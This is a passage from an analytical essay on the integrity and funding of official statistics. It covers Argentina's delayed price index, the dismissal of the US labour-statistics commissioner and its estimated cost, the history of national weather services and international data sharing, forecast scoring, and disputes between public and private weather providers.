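*Lies, damned lies, and statistics*, a report from that June, says that Todesca's team took its weights from household spending surveys of 2004 and 2005 to save time, and that he expected a new survey to be ready in 2018. Ten years later, INDEC still uses the old weights, and Fortune (2026) lists DVDs and landline phones among the goods that count heavily in the basket. INDEC had a new index ready, with weights from a 2017–18 survey, and had announced that it would publish it on February 10, 2026. On February 2 its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the new index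 "until the disinflation process is consolidated" and said that it would make virtually no difference, MercoPress (2026) reports. The American Statistical Association (2026) accused the government of "once again interfering" with official statistics. INDEC had still not made the change in early December, according to La Arena's *Indec* (2026).

Caputo was partly right about the size of the effect. A private estimate in El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* puts inflation since December 2023 at 344.3 percent under the postponed method, 15.5 points above the official figure. After such large rises, prices are only about 3.6 percent higher than the official index shows. In March 2011, the gap between Cavallo's index and the official one was nearly 50 percent. But if the new method makes so little difference, inflation is no reason to postpone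 it. INDEC could also have published both versions, as BLS did when it tested new ways of treating house prices in 1980. Instead, Caputo decided when the method could change, even though the index is used to judge his own policy.

### The end of the free online index

A free online index would have been useful in this dispute, but the Billion Prices Project is no longer active. A Princeton University catalogue entry dates it from 2008 to 2016. PriceStats, a company that grew out of the project, supplied an Argentine index to Cavallo's public website from 2012. The site's owners stopped publishing this index in February 2018 to concentrate on Venezuela, according to *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017), a history they later extended. The financial group State Street, which sells PriceStats figures to clients, bought the company in November 2025, as Basar (2025) reports in *State Street Aims to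 Fill Gap in Alternative Economic Data*.

The collection of online prices has continued for almost two decades, but Argentines had free access to the results for only about one decade, and nobody had promised them more. Once Argentina's official figures had recovered, the founders reasonably turned their small team's attention to Venezuela. Eight years later, the Argentine government was again deciding which price index the public could see. The project also depended on official statistics for its category weights, which came from INDEC's older work, and for evidence of its accuracy, which came from matching the official indexes of countries that had not falsified theirs.

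### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On August 1, 2025, BLS reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, the Senate had confirmed her for a four-year term beginning in January 2024, with 86 votes, including that of JD Vance, now the vice president.

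Trump gave his reasons on social media, writing that McEntarfer had "faked the Jobs Numbers" before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, and that the new figures "were RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". He cited as proof two corrections to BLS figures, which had overstated job growth by about 818,000 in the year to March 2024 and by 112,000 in August and September 2024.

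The timing of both corrections counts against Trump's claim that the numbers were faked to help Harris. BLS announced the larger one in August 2024, during the campaign, and the smaller one four days before the vote. Someone faking numbers to help her would have held the corrections until after the election. The administration has never produced evidence of manipulation. The Miami Herald's *Trump nominee to head Bureau of Labor Statistics does not believe data were faked* (2026) reports that Brett Matsumoto, whom Trump later chose to head BLS, told the Senate that he had not believed the data were faked and that technical reasons could explain the large revisions. His testimony carries more weight because he had reason to agree with the president.

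The jobs figure comes from a monthly survey of employers, many of whom reply late. BLS publishes a first estimate on time, revises it twice as more replies arrive, and once a year corrects the total against state unemployment insurance records. If 70 of 100 equally large firms reply by the first deadline and their staff has grown by 1 percent on average, BLS in effect assumes that the other 30 grew at the same rate. If those 30 turn out to have shrunk by 1 percent, the growth estimate falls from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, though nobody has made a mistake.

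The August revision was large but not unheard of. Nicholas Bloom, Erica Groshen, Duncan Hobbs and Michael Strain compared 482 jobs reports since 1985 and found 27 with bigger revisions. The average revision was about 79,000 jobs. According to a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted in August 2026, revisions added 1.9 million jobs in 2021 and removed more than a million a year in 2024 and 2025. The early figures had therefore made President Biden's first year look worse than it was. The column argues that more accurate data would have led the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates sooner in the first period and cut them sooner in the second. Trump was complaining about a real problem, but its cause was late and missing survey replies.

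### A year without a confirmed commissioner

Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had argued for publishing the jobs figures quarterly instead of monthly. Several key Republican senators refused to meet him, and the White House withdrew the nomination, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026). Trump's second nominee, Matsumoto, had worked at BLS since 2015 and was on loan to the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed him on August 7, 2026, and he took office four days later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner* (2026).

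In his opening statement to the Senate committee (*Opening Statement of Brett Matsumoto*, 2026), Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce such changes in advance along with the research behind them. He called the fall in response rates his priority and said he also wanted to improve the measurement of new technologies such as artificial intelligence.

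### Fewer answers and fewer staff

The monthly survey behind the unemployment rate goes to about 60,000 households. Nearly nine in ten answered it a decade ago, and fewer than seven in ten do now, according to The Economist's *Bad government statistics can cost the economy billions* (2026). The response rate of the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which asks families what they buy, has dropped from 68 to 40 percent. Missing answers make a sample less representative and the monthly figures more volatile. Matsumoto told the senators that missing answers might already be affecting revisions.

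BLS has fewer people to follow up on missing answers. It lost between a fifth and a quarter of its staff in little more than a year, according to Bloomberg Tax, and about 2,000 remain. In February 2026, 13 of its 35 leadership posts were vacant, and a hiring freeze prevented it from filling them. Groshen, who ran the bureau under President Obama and into Trump's first term, told Bloomberg Tax that economists with doctorates were collecting data, normally a job for field staff, and that the budget had been nearly flat for over a decade. The budget was $704 million in fiscal year 2025.

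The effects were visible before the dismissal. According to news reports in the last week of July 2025, BLS had failed to collect almost 20 percent of that month's price data. During the government shutdown that autumn, BLS collected too little data to publish any CPI for October, so the series has a permanent gap.

### What the dismissal cost

*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, April 2026) estimates the value of trust in these figures from the output the United States lost because the dismissal made people uncertain.

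They measured uncertainty with an index that Bloom helped create. Each day, it divides the number of newspaper articles that contain terms about uncertainty over economic policy by the number of all articles. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before August 1 and 378.0 in the week that began that day, a rise of 50 percent. Comparing whole weeks removes the effect of weekends, when newspapers carry different amounts of news.

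Other news, including the jobs revision itself, could have caused part of the rise. So the researchers looked at how the index had moved after earlier reports and found that larger revisions were followed by slightly larger increases. A revision of 258,000 accounted for about 8 points of the rise, leaving 118.4 points.

Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had also announced her resignation that afternoon, so the researchers used counts of Google News articles to make two estimates of the dismissal's share of the remaining rise. McEntarfer's name appeared in 400 articles and Kugler's in 168, which puts the share at 70 percent. Of the 253 articles that contained the word "uncertainty", 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS, which puts it at 18.6 percent, or 22 points. The researchers chose the lower share as their baseline.

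The last step turns points into dollars. Earlier research by Bloom and others had found that a rise of 90 points lasting a month goes with a fall of 1.1 percent in industrial production. The researchers applied that percentage to the whole economy, and scaled it down for a smaller rise that lasted one week:

(22 ÷ 90) × 1.1 percent × (12 ÷ 52) × $31,098 billion = about $19.3 billion

The same method gives a loss of about 31,000 jobs. Dividing the output loss by the bureau's budget gives $27 for every dollar, which the researchers round down to "about $25". The other ways of dividing up the rise give much larger results:

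| Share of the rise blamed on the dismissal | Points on the index | Lost output | Loss per dollar of BLS budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, apart from the jobs revision | 118.4 | $103.9 billion | $148 |
| McEntarfer's share of articles naming her or Kugler | 83.4 | $73.2 billion | $104 |
| Share of "uncertainty" articles that mention her or BLS (baseline) | 22.0 | $19.3 billion | $27 |

The baseline is the most cautious of these, but it depends on 47 articles, some of which may have been about the weak jobs figures and not the dismissal. Tariffs were also a bigger story that week. On July 31 Trump had signed an order setting new tariffs on dozens of countries, and tariffs had driven the index all year. The baseline accounts for tariff coverage only through the share of articles that did not mention McEntarfer or BLS.

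The conversion to output is weaker still. A count of newspaper articles reflects what editors found interesting, and the study has no evidence that firms changed their plans because of the dismissal. Industrial production usually swings more than the rest of the economy, so applying its fall to all output probably exaggerates the loss. The formula also uses a full year's output, $31,098 billion, as if the fall lasted a year. If output had recovered after three months, the loss would be about $7 per budget dollar.

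Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty might only delay investment, but they reply that doubts about the data may outlast the headlines and that a firm that puts off a research project may never start it. They also consider their estimate conservative, because the public lost only a little trust and BLS figures have many other uses. Both points are reasonable, but neither makes the $25 more exact. Congress also can't use the ratio to work out what another dollar for BLS would buy, since the loss came from a dismissal and not from a budget cut. The researchers also had reason to welcome the result, since Groshen once led the bureau and they thank McEntarfer for comments. The study makes it plausible that the dismissal did economic harm, but the amount could easily be several times smaller or larger.

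### False figures and missing ones

While INDEC published false price figures, shops in Argentina still displayed the real prices, so a researcher abroad could measure the difference. A weakened survey is harder to check, because nobody can find out what the households that ignored it would have answered, or go back to October 2025 to collect that month's prices. Bloomberg's economists gathered their own prices, which suggest that the cost of Trump's tariffs peaked that month, but there is no official index to compare them with.

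The repairs also differ. INDEC regained the IMF's approval within a year of a change of government, because its new managers could start collecting and publishing honest prices. BLS was already publishing honest figures. It needs more survey replies and more experienced staff, which a commissioner cannot just order. Heckman (2026) reports in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* that experts expect the lost expertise to take time to replace.

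Opinions differ on which kind of damage to the Bureau of Labor Statistics is worse. The Economist suspects a president's open attack may do more harm than a slow fall in response rates. Heidi Shierholz, the president of the Economic Policy Institute, thinks whistleblowers would expose any tampering, and worries more about Trump's rhetoric and the withholding of resources. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues covers a single week, so it cannot show which is worse. Response rates had been falling for years before Trump dismissed McEntarfer, and would have needed attention even if he had not. The two problems may also make each other worse, since people who believe the figures are rigged have little reason to answer the survey.

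In February 2026, Aaron Sojourner, a labor economist who had once held Matsumoto's post at the White House, told Bloomberg Tax that BLS had so far kept its integrity. Matsumoto's promise to leave changes in methods to career staff should help protect the bureau's integrity, but the promise binds only him, and the president can remove him as easily as he removed McEntarfer.

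## How national weather services built a shared observing network

A government needs other countries' data to forecast its weather, but not to count its unemployed. A storm that moves at 50 kilometers an hour and will arrive in 24 hours is now 1,200 kilometers away, often over the sea or another country. Forecasters need recent readings from there that are comparable with the readings at home. States therefore had a stronger selfish reason to agree on methods and give away data for weather than they ever had for wages or prices.

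### FitzRoy's office

At a conference in Brussels in 1853, governments agreed to collect ships' weather observations and share them, according to the Met Office, Britain's weather service. A year later Britain set up a Meteorological Department in the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, under Robert FitzRoy, a naval officer. *The History of the British Meteorological Office to 1905* (Burton, 1989) describes an office of three clerks with about £4,200 a year. FitzRoy lent instruments to ships, whose captains returned their records weeks or months later, and the clerks turned these into wind statistics for each part of the ocean. Burton finds no sign that anyone questioned whether the state should pay for this.

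The electric telegraph made storm warnings possible because messages could travel faster than the weather. After a storm in the Black Sea sank the French warship *Henri IV*, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that observers could have tracked the storm across Europe, and the French government put him in charge of a network of telegraph stations. He published daily bulletins but no predictions. In October 1859 another storm wrecked the *Royal Charter* off the Welsh island of Anglesey and killed nearly everyone aboard. FitzRoy was convinced that a warning system would have prevented the disaster, and in June 1860 the Board of Trade let him build one.

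Within three months FitzRoy had instruments at thirteen coastal stations. The telegraph clerks who read them got printed instructions but no training. He also exchanged readings with Paris every day, sending five from Britain and receiving six from the continent. He sent out his first storm warnings in February 1861, and the ports that received them hoisted cones and drums to show sailors what wind to expect. In August he started daily forecasts, which newspapers printed, although the Board had authorized only storm warnings.

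### The inquiry that ended the forecasts

Some scientists thought FitzRoy's methods unsound. By his own account, he also had enemies among would-be sellers of weather information and among shipowners, who lost money when captains heeded a warning and stayed in port. In April 1865, overworked, in poor health and short of money, he killed himself. The Board of Trade then set up a three-man inquiry led by the scientist Francis Galton.

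Galton's report of April 1866 recommended ending the daily forecasts. It found some use in the storm warnings and advised keeping them, provided that someone defined and tested the principles behind them. It judged the warnings' accuracy using observers from another branch of the Board of Trade, who recorded the wind along the coast for 72 hours after each warning. If FitzRoy warned a stretch of coast with nine observers and only one recorded a gale, Galton counted one correct warning and eight wrong ones, a score of 11 percent. Under the practice of Burton's day, the whole stretch would count as one sea area, and the score would be 100 percent.

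Burton scored the warnings of December 1863 both ways. Galton's method made 236 of 387 correct, or 61 percent, and counting by sea area made 68 of 76 correct, or about 90 percent. Burton, a professional meteorologist, plainly sides with FitzRoy, and his own method is lenient, since it counts a warning as correct if a single gale occurs anywhere in the area within three days. But FitzRoy had not promised a gale at every harbor, and he had objected to counting by harbor before Galton did it. The observers also stood on land, where the wind is usually weaker than at sea.

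Galton's second argument against the forecasts was that if a forecast depends on three rules and each is right 80 percent of the time, all three will be right only 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This calculation holds only if the rules fail independently. A falling barometer and a wind from the south often precede the same storm, so a forecaster who sees both should be more confident.

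The last public forecast appeared on May 28, 1866, according to the Met Office. A committee of scientists chosen by the Royal Society took over the office, and around December it stopped the storm warnings too, although Galton had advised keeping them. The Manchester Chamber of Commerce, the port of Leith and many others protested. In 1867, after a large deputation called on the minister, the Board of Trade told the committee that it would lose its grant unless it issued warnings. The committee still declined to "prognosticate weather". From the end of that year it telegraphed news of storms already under way, and captains had to work out for themselves where the storms were going. It restored full warnings in March 1874 and public forecasts in 1879. Robert Scott, who ran the office, wrote in 1887 that its principles of forecasting were "mainly the same" as FitzRoy's.

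The committee had the independence that American labor statisticians lacked under Nixon, and used it to withhold information that sailors wanted. The ministry was right to overrule the committee, though its members had a respectable reason, since nobody could yet explain why FitzRoy's rules worked. A measuring body needs protection when it chooses its methods, but it is much less clear that it should also decide which questions are worth answering.

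### The American service under the Army

In 1870 the U.S. Congress passed and President Ulysses Grant signed a resolution authorizing the Secretary of War to create a weather service, which the Army's Signal Service ran under General Albert Myer. At 7:35 a.m. on November 1, 1870, sergeants at 24 stations took the country's first simultaneous observations and telegraphed them to Washington, according to the National Park Service. The Army could order its observers to read their instruments at the same minute, which matters because air pressure changes by the hour. If observers read the barometer at seven in Chicago and at noon in New York, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the place or the time.

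The Signal Corps was a poor long-term home for the weather service, however. By the 1880s weather duties left the Corps little time for military work, according to the National Museum of the United States Army's *National Weather Bureau*. The service's disbursing officer was indicted for embezzlement in 1881, which hurt its standing, and three years later a smaller budget forced it to close 18 stations. Meanwhile, farmers had become some of its most important users, according to the National Weather Service's *The Weather Bureau Begins*. Congress's *Act of Oct. 1, 1890* moved the civilian work to a new Weather Bureau in the Department of Agriculture from July 1, 1891. The act kept these duties together, whereas Britain had put its weather office under managers who disapproved of its work.

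### From Vienna to the World Weather Watch

A network also needs comparable readings from all its stations. When Scott inspected the British telegraph stations after FitzRoy's death, he found three thermometers under railway station roofs and another in an almost closed box. Some clerks gave the wind's direction from true north and others from magnetic north, and they guessed its strength. If one country's stations differed this much, a map combining several countries' readings could show weather that did not exist.

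In 1873 the heads of many weather services met in Vienna for the first International Meteorological Congress and began working out common rules for instruments, observing hours and telegraph codes. The International Meteorological Organization grew out of this meeting. Its members were the directors of weather services, not their governments, so it could recommend practices but not require states to follow them. The recommendations still had influence. Burton reports that opinions expressed at Vienna helped persuade the British committee to bring back full storm warnings the next year.

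In 1950 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which states join by treaty, replaced the International Meteorological Organization. The WMO is now a United Nations agency with 193 member states and territories. Its main joint system, the World Weather Watch, dates from the 1960s. Stations, ships, aircraft, balloons and satellites take readings, many of them at fixed hours. Each national service puts its readings into a common code and sends them over a shared telecommunications network. A few world and regional centers then feed the readings into computer models and send the results back to the members.

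No single body owns the network. Each state pays for its own stations and in return receives forecasts that it could not produce alone. This is the public model spread across many governments, with the advantage that no single government can falsify all the data.

### What members must share

National weather services exchanged data freely, largely out of habit, until the 1980s, when several governments told their services to earn money and some services began to restrict their data. Zillman (2019), who was the WMO's first vice-president at the time, recalls in *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40* that the organization came close to a "data war". Delegates to its 1995 congress negotiated late into the night for weeks and adopted a compromise on June 21.

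The compromise, WMO's *Resolution 40 (Cg-XII)*, separated "essential" data, which members "shall" share, from "additional" data, which they "should" share. "Free and unrestricted" meant that a member could charge for copying and delivery but not for the data, and could not favor one recipient over another. In 2021 the WMO replaced the resolution with a single policy that also covers climate, water, oceans and ice, and that calls the two categories "core" and "recommended" data.

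| | 1995 resolution | 2021 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Members must share free | Six-hourly surface readings from regional networks; all available ship, aircraft and balloon reports; severe weather warnings; agreed satellite data | Readings from a new Global Basic Observing Network; agreed satellite data; output of designated forecasting centers |
| Members should share, but may set conditions | Additional data, with limits on commercial re-export | Recommended data, such as readings from regional networks, with conditions on use |
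| Research and education, for noncommercial work | Free access to all data exchanged through the WMO | Free access to all recommended data exchanged through the WMO |

Although the 2021 policy uses the word "shall," in principle it creates no new duties by itself, because the binding lists are in the organization's technical regulations (WMO, 2023). Those regulations require each member to run surface stations at most 200 kilometers apart and to report from them every hour. The policy (WMO, 2021) also recognizes the right of governments to decide how, and how much, they share once they have "done their utmost" to comply, and it sets no penalty for failing to comply. Under the 1995 rules, a service could cut off additional data to a member that ignored its conditions. For core data, the main pressure to share is reciprocity, since a country that withholds its readings gives others a reason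 to do the same.

### Paying for stations in poorer countries

Making observations compulsory does not produce them where there are no stations. The Global Basic Observing Network has been compulsory since 2023, but nearly 90 percent of the required observations are still missing across 77 of the poorest countries and small island states, according to WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026). In 39 countries affected by conflict or weak government, only seven surface stations are reporting.

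The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a United Nations fund that opened in July 2022, pays to fill these gaps. Its director, Repnik (2026), describes its design in *Innovating ways to support developing countries*. The fund gives grants, not loans, pays according to results, and covers the cost of running stations as well as building them. Weather services from richer countries give technical advice. The fund uses grants because the readings benefit forecasters everywhere, so a poor country that borrowed to collect them would be paying for a service to the rest of the world.

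The practical obstacles are often local. In Madagascar, power cuts stopped forecasters from reaching their data until the fund paid for solar power. In the Solomon Islands, workers had to clear unexploded Second World War munitions before building. In Mozambique, inspectors rejected a site because a neighboring building shaded the station.

The fund's weakness is its financing. By April 2026, twelve funders had pledged $150 million, and the fund had approved $126 million for investment in 23 countries (SOFF, *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report*, 2026). By July, the number of countries had reached 26. More than 100 have asked for help, and the fund needs another $150 million by 2027. It has planned a bond to attract foundations and private investors, but for now its continuity depends on the aid budgets of a dozen funders, most of them European governments.

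The fund supports its case with experiments by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, in which extra observations cut forecast errors by more than 30 percent in Africa and up to 20 percent in the Pacific islands. These large gains are in the regions that get the stations. The fund has asked for further experiments on forecasts one to five days ahead, when missing African data would have had more time to affect forecasts for other continents. It is physically plausible that donors benefit too, and those experiments should show how much. Poorer countries already get something in return, since the European center now gives all WMO members free access to a forecast dataset developed through the fund, according to Snell (2026), in *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services*.

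### Scoring a forecast

The network that supplies a forecaster with readings also supplies the answer a day or two later. Modern weather services often give probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance of rain, and a common way to score them comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who published it in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

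A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1. Here are three forecasters over four days:

| Day | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Rain | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Tuesday | Dry | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Wednesday | Dry | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Thursday | Rain | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Score | | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A's score is (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3²) ÷ 4, or about 0.04. C was exactly right on three days out of four but did no better than B, who never committed to either outcome, because the rule heavily penalizes forecasts that are certain and wrong.

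The rule also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 percent and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100 percent to sound decisive, it rises to 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. Four days of scores reveal little, but a weather service collects 365 results a year for each place, so a habit of exaggeration soon shows up in its average. Scoring works this way only if the rule is fixed in advance, because otherwise someone can choose a flattering or harsh rule afterward, as the dispute over FitzRoy's warnings showed.

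### Why estimates of AI's effect on jobs escape this check

Many of the best-known estimates make no prediction that could later prove right or wrong. A measure of AI exposure, for example, estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Even a forecast with a number and a date is hard to score. Suppose an economist predicts that AI will remove 10 percent of customer service jobs within three years, and the number of jobs then falls by 6 percent. AI may have removed 10 percent while rising demand restored some of them, or a recession may have caused the entire decline.

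Unlike rainfall, the number of jobs there would have been without AI can't be observed. Economists can estimate it by comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, but they can only check that estimate against other estimates. The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the choice between nine harbors and one coast did in 1866.

A three-year forecast can be scored only after three years, by which time both AI and the job market have changed. BLS may also revise the employment figures, as it did in August 2025. A forecast can change its own outcome if students read it and avoid the occupation.

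Readers could still check some predictions about AI within months. For example, a research group could publish its forecast of the Census Bureau's next AI adoption rate, or of employment in one occupation next year, and readers could compare it with the actual figure. A good record would show that the group can predict adoption or employment, but not that it has correctly separated AI's effect from other causes. A producer whose estimates of AI's effect favor its funders might go uncorrected for years, so published methods and access to the underlying data matter even more than they do for weather forecasts.

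## Where public weather services end and private companies begin

Under the rules for exchanging weather data between countries, each government could largely decide what to charge its own companies for readings. The United States gave the readings away, while most European governments sold them. In both places, companies also fought with the public services over who should make the finished forecasts.

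### Free data in America, paid data in Europe

American law bars federal agencies from charging more for public information than it costs to distribute, or restricting its resale, according to the National Academies' *Legal, Social, Policy, and Economic Framework*. Britain chose cost recovery, and in 1996 the Met Office became a trading fund, a government body that must cover most of its costs from sales.

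The case for charging for weather data is that the businesses that profit from it should pay for it, instead of taxpayers. The case against charging is that an extra copy costs almost nothing to supply. If a data set costs £1,000 and a small firm could make £500 from it, the firm won't buy it. The weather service then earns nothing from that firm, and the firm never makes what it would have made with the data.

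Weiss (2002) reported in *Borders in Cyberspace* that the United States had about 400 commercial weather firms with 4,000 employees, while Europe, with an economy of similar size, had 30 firms with 300 employees. He attributed the difference mainly to Europe's restrictive data policies. However, he worked for the US National Weather Service, and his counts came from trade associations whose members wanted cheap data. Europe was also divided into many national markets and languages, which would have kept weather firms small even with free data.

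Weiss's broadest comparison is weaker. He cited an estimate by the consultants PIRA International that public information was worth €750 billion a year to the American economy and €68 billion to the European Union's. *Open data beoordelingsraamwerk* (van Loenen and Welle Donker, 2014), a review for two Dutch ministries, found that the American figure included about €460 billion for film, broadcasting and telecommunications. Without those industries it falls to about €300 billion, most of which comes from counting the entire publishing industry. The review also found no sound evidence that the huge gains predicted for open data had occurred.

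### How little the sales brought in

The stronger argument against cost recovery is that it recovered very little. *Models of Public Sector Information Provision via Trading Funds* (Newbery, Bently and Pollock, 2008) examines the question for the British Treasury and business ministry. The Met Office took in £168 million in 2006–07, but £125 million came from other parts of government, and sales of basic data to outside companies brought in only £390,000.

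They estimated that giving the basic data away would cost the government about £260,000 a year, after extra tax receipts, and produce about £1.3 million in benefits for everyone else. The benefit estimate depends on two assumptions: how much demand would grow as the price fell, and how much value others would create by building on the data. For radar images, they assumed high values for both and estimated £616,000 of benefits from data that had sold for £109,000. For the output of forecasting models, they assumed lower values and estimated only £425,000 of benefits from data that had sold for £237,000. They estimated a net benefit from free release for every product, but nobody had observed the benefits.

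Newbery and his coauthors also left out a cost that mattered to the Met Office, which expected new competitors to take between £200,000 and £3 million a year from its sales of finished forecasts. They reasoned that the competitors and their customers would probably gain more than the Met Office lost. That is reasonable for the country as a whole, but £3 million is nearly eight times the lost data sales, and the Met Office had to balance its own budget.

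A weather service that sold both raw data and finished forecasts also had a reason to harm its rivals. In 1999 the Finnish Meteorological Institute supplied private forecasters for six months with radar images containing false echoes that looked like rain, while it used clean images itself. The Finnish competition authority recommended a fine of about €33,500, according to Weiss. *Der Spiegel* accused Germany's national service of selling finished forecasts to broadcasters for no more than it charged rival firms for the raw data.

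### What happened when prices fell

*Pricing Of Public Sector Information Study* (de Vries, Kapff and colleagues, 2011), a report for the European Commission, describes four European weather services that cut their prices early enough for researchers to study the effects.

| Country | Change of policy | Income from selling data to companies, 2010 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Ended its commercial business from 1999 and later cut the price of the full data set by 80 percent | €0.25 million, on a budget of €56 million | Private weather firms' turnover rose 400 percent and their employment 300 percent |
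| Norway | Made all its data free in 2007 | None, on a budget of €58 million | Weekly users rose from about 100 to 3,000 |
| Germany | Withdrew from forecasting for the media and released more data free | €2 million, on a budget of €215 million | Users of the free server tripled in about three years |
| Slovenia | Put basic data online free in 2009 | €0.36 million, on a budget of €6 million | No change in the number of paying customers or in revenue |

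The Dutch figures are the most impressive and the hardest to interpret. They cover about a decade in which the internet and mobile phones created new ways to sell forecasts in every country, and they are not compared with figures from a similar country that kept its prices high. De Vries and colleagues write only that the change "likely contributed" to the growth. The results from Slovenia suggest that free data does little when few companies are ready to use it. But the costs were small in all four countries, so the policy did not need large benefits to be worthwhile.

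An association of private German forecasters opposed free data and lobbied to limit what the national weather service gave away, because some of its members made their living from simple products that the public could now get for free. Firms with more elaborate products did not object. An established company may prefer to pay a high price for data if that keeps newcomers out.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 35 countries support, followed later. Its members agreed in 2019 to open its data in stages, and on October 1, 2025 it put its entire catalogue of current forecasts under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, with attribution. Anyone can download a subset at 25-kilometer resolution without paying, and the center planned to add its 9-kilometer forecasts, with a two-hour delay, later in 2026. Customers who want the full volume sooner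 still pay for delivery, but not for the data (ECMWF, 2025). According to ECMWF, the number of these high-volume users grew by 46 percent during the transition, so opening the data did not end demand for the paid service.

A few public weather services still operate commercially. The Met Office remains a trading fund, although it now releases much of its data for free. New Zealand's MetService calls itself the only national weather agency run on a fully commercial basis. It made an operating profit of NZ$2.83 million in 2024/25, and its customers include the government, which pays it for public forecasts and warnings.

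### The American quarrel over finished forecasts

American companies got the data free, so they argued with the weather service about forecasts. A company might spend years developing a product, only for the service to offer something similar free. One firm had agreed in 1994 to create an ultraviolet index with the eye-care company Bausch & Lomb, when the government had none. The National Academies' *Private Sector Comments*, an appendix to a review of the field, includes complaints from this firm and others.

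The National Research Council's *Fair Weather* (2003) examined a 1991 policy meant to divide the work between the National Weather Service and private companies. Its wording was so broad that companies and officials interpreted it differently. Some companies took it to mean that the service should stop offering anything a business wished to sell, which the committee thought was inconsistent with federal law. An 1890 law makes the service responsible for distributing weather information for agriculture and commerce, as well as for storm warnings.

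The committee accepted that companies are often better at serving particular customers, such as a ski resort that needs its own snow forecast. It wanted the government to remain the main collector of data, which cost the weather service $88 million to collect in 2003 but almost nothing to share. For disputed products that fell between data collection and customized services, it recommended an open decision process instead of a fixed list of roles. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, replaced the 1991 policy in 2004.

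The companies wanted a firmer boundary. On April 14, 2005, Senator Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania introduced the *National Weather Services Duties Act of 2005* (2005), which would have barred the National Weather Service from providing anything "that is or could be provided by the private sector". The bill made exceptions for severe weather warnings, aviation duties under international agreements, and products that the Secretary of Commerce found companies unwilling or unable to supply. It would also have required the service to issue its data in real time as far as practicable.

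Pennsylvania was home to at least 14 commercial weather companies, including AccuWeather, one of the largest. Fox News' *Storm Brews Over Santorum PAC's Weather Dealings* reported that AccuWeather's chief executive, Joel Myers, gave $2,000 to Santorum's political action committee two days before Santorum introduced the bill. Myers and his brother Barry, the executive vice president, had given Santorum and the Republican Party more than $11,000 since 2003. Santorum replied that he had worked on the issue for three years and happened to hold a fundraiser in the company's home town that week. The donations prove little, because they were small for a senator who expected to raise $25 million and he already had an obvious reason to help an industry in his own state.

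AccuWeather had a commercial interest in the bill, but it also had a serious argument. Barry Myers told ABC News (*Storm Brewing Over Weather Service Access*, 2005) that his company competed with other companies every day and had to compete with the government too. He also argued that the National Weather Service neglected its warnings while it improved its website. Santorum noted that the bill would largely restore the rule in force until 2004.

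But the bill did more than protect companies from unfair competition. Almost any forecast "could be" provided by somebody, so companies would not have had to show that they offered it at a reasonable price, or at all. The pilots' association objected that its members would have to pay again for forecasts they had already paid for as taxpayers. Senator Bill Nelson of Florida pointed out that the service's website had received nine billion hits when four hurricanes struck his state in 2004. The bill died without a vote.

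In October 2017 President Trump nominated Barry Myers, AccuWeather's chief executive, to lead NOAA. Supporters valued his knowledge of the industry, and Myers promised to leave the company and sell his shares. Critics objected that his brothers would still own much of it, and that a NOAA administrator can influence which free products the weather service offers. The Senate never voted on the nomination, and Myers withdrew in November 2019 because of ill health. NOAA did not change its policy on his behalf, but the episode shows why selling shares may not end a conflict of interest.

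### Readings from private satellites

Meanwhile, companies had begun to collect observations as well as use them. Small private satellites can measure the atmosphere by receiving radio signals from a navigation satellite as it sets behind the Earth. The air bends and delays the signals by an amount that depends on its temperature and moisture. NOAA began testing this data in 2016, signed its first contracts for routine purchases with Spire and GeoOptics in 2020, and began using the readings in its forecasts the next year.

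Buying readings can be cheaper than building satellites, and buying from two suppliers gives the government some protection if one fails. The main difficulty is sharing the data. A company that sells readings to several countries loses customers if the first buyer gives them to everyone, so it will charge more for the right to share them. If the government buys the cheaper licence, its forecasts may improve while foreign services and universities lose access. A purchased series also ends if the company closes or the contract lapses, unless the government keeps some instruments of its own.

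### Fewer people and fewer balloons

The public part of the network depends on staff. The National Weather Service normally launches balloons twice a day from about 90 stations to measure temperature, humidity and wind at different heights in the atmosphere. In March 2025 it announced that it was suspending launches at Omaha and Rapid City and halving them at six other stations because their forecast offices were understaffed. This cut ten of the roughly 180 daily launches. The service had already stopped launches at Kotzebue, Alaska.

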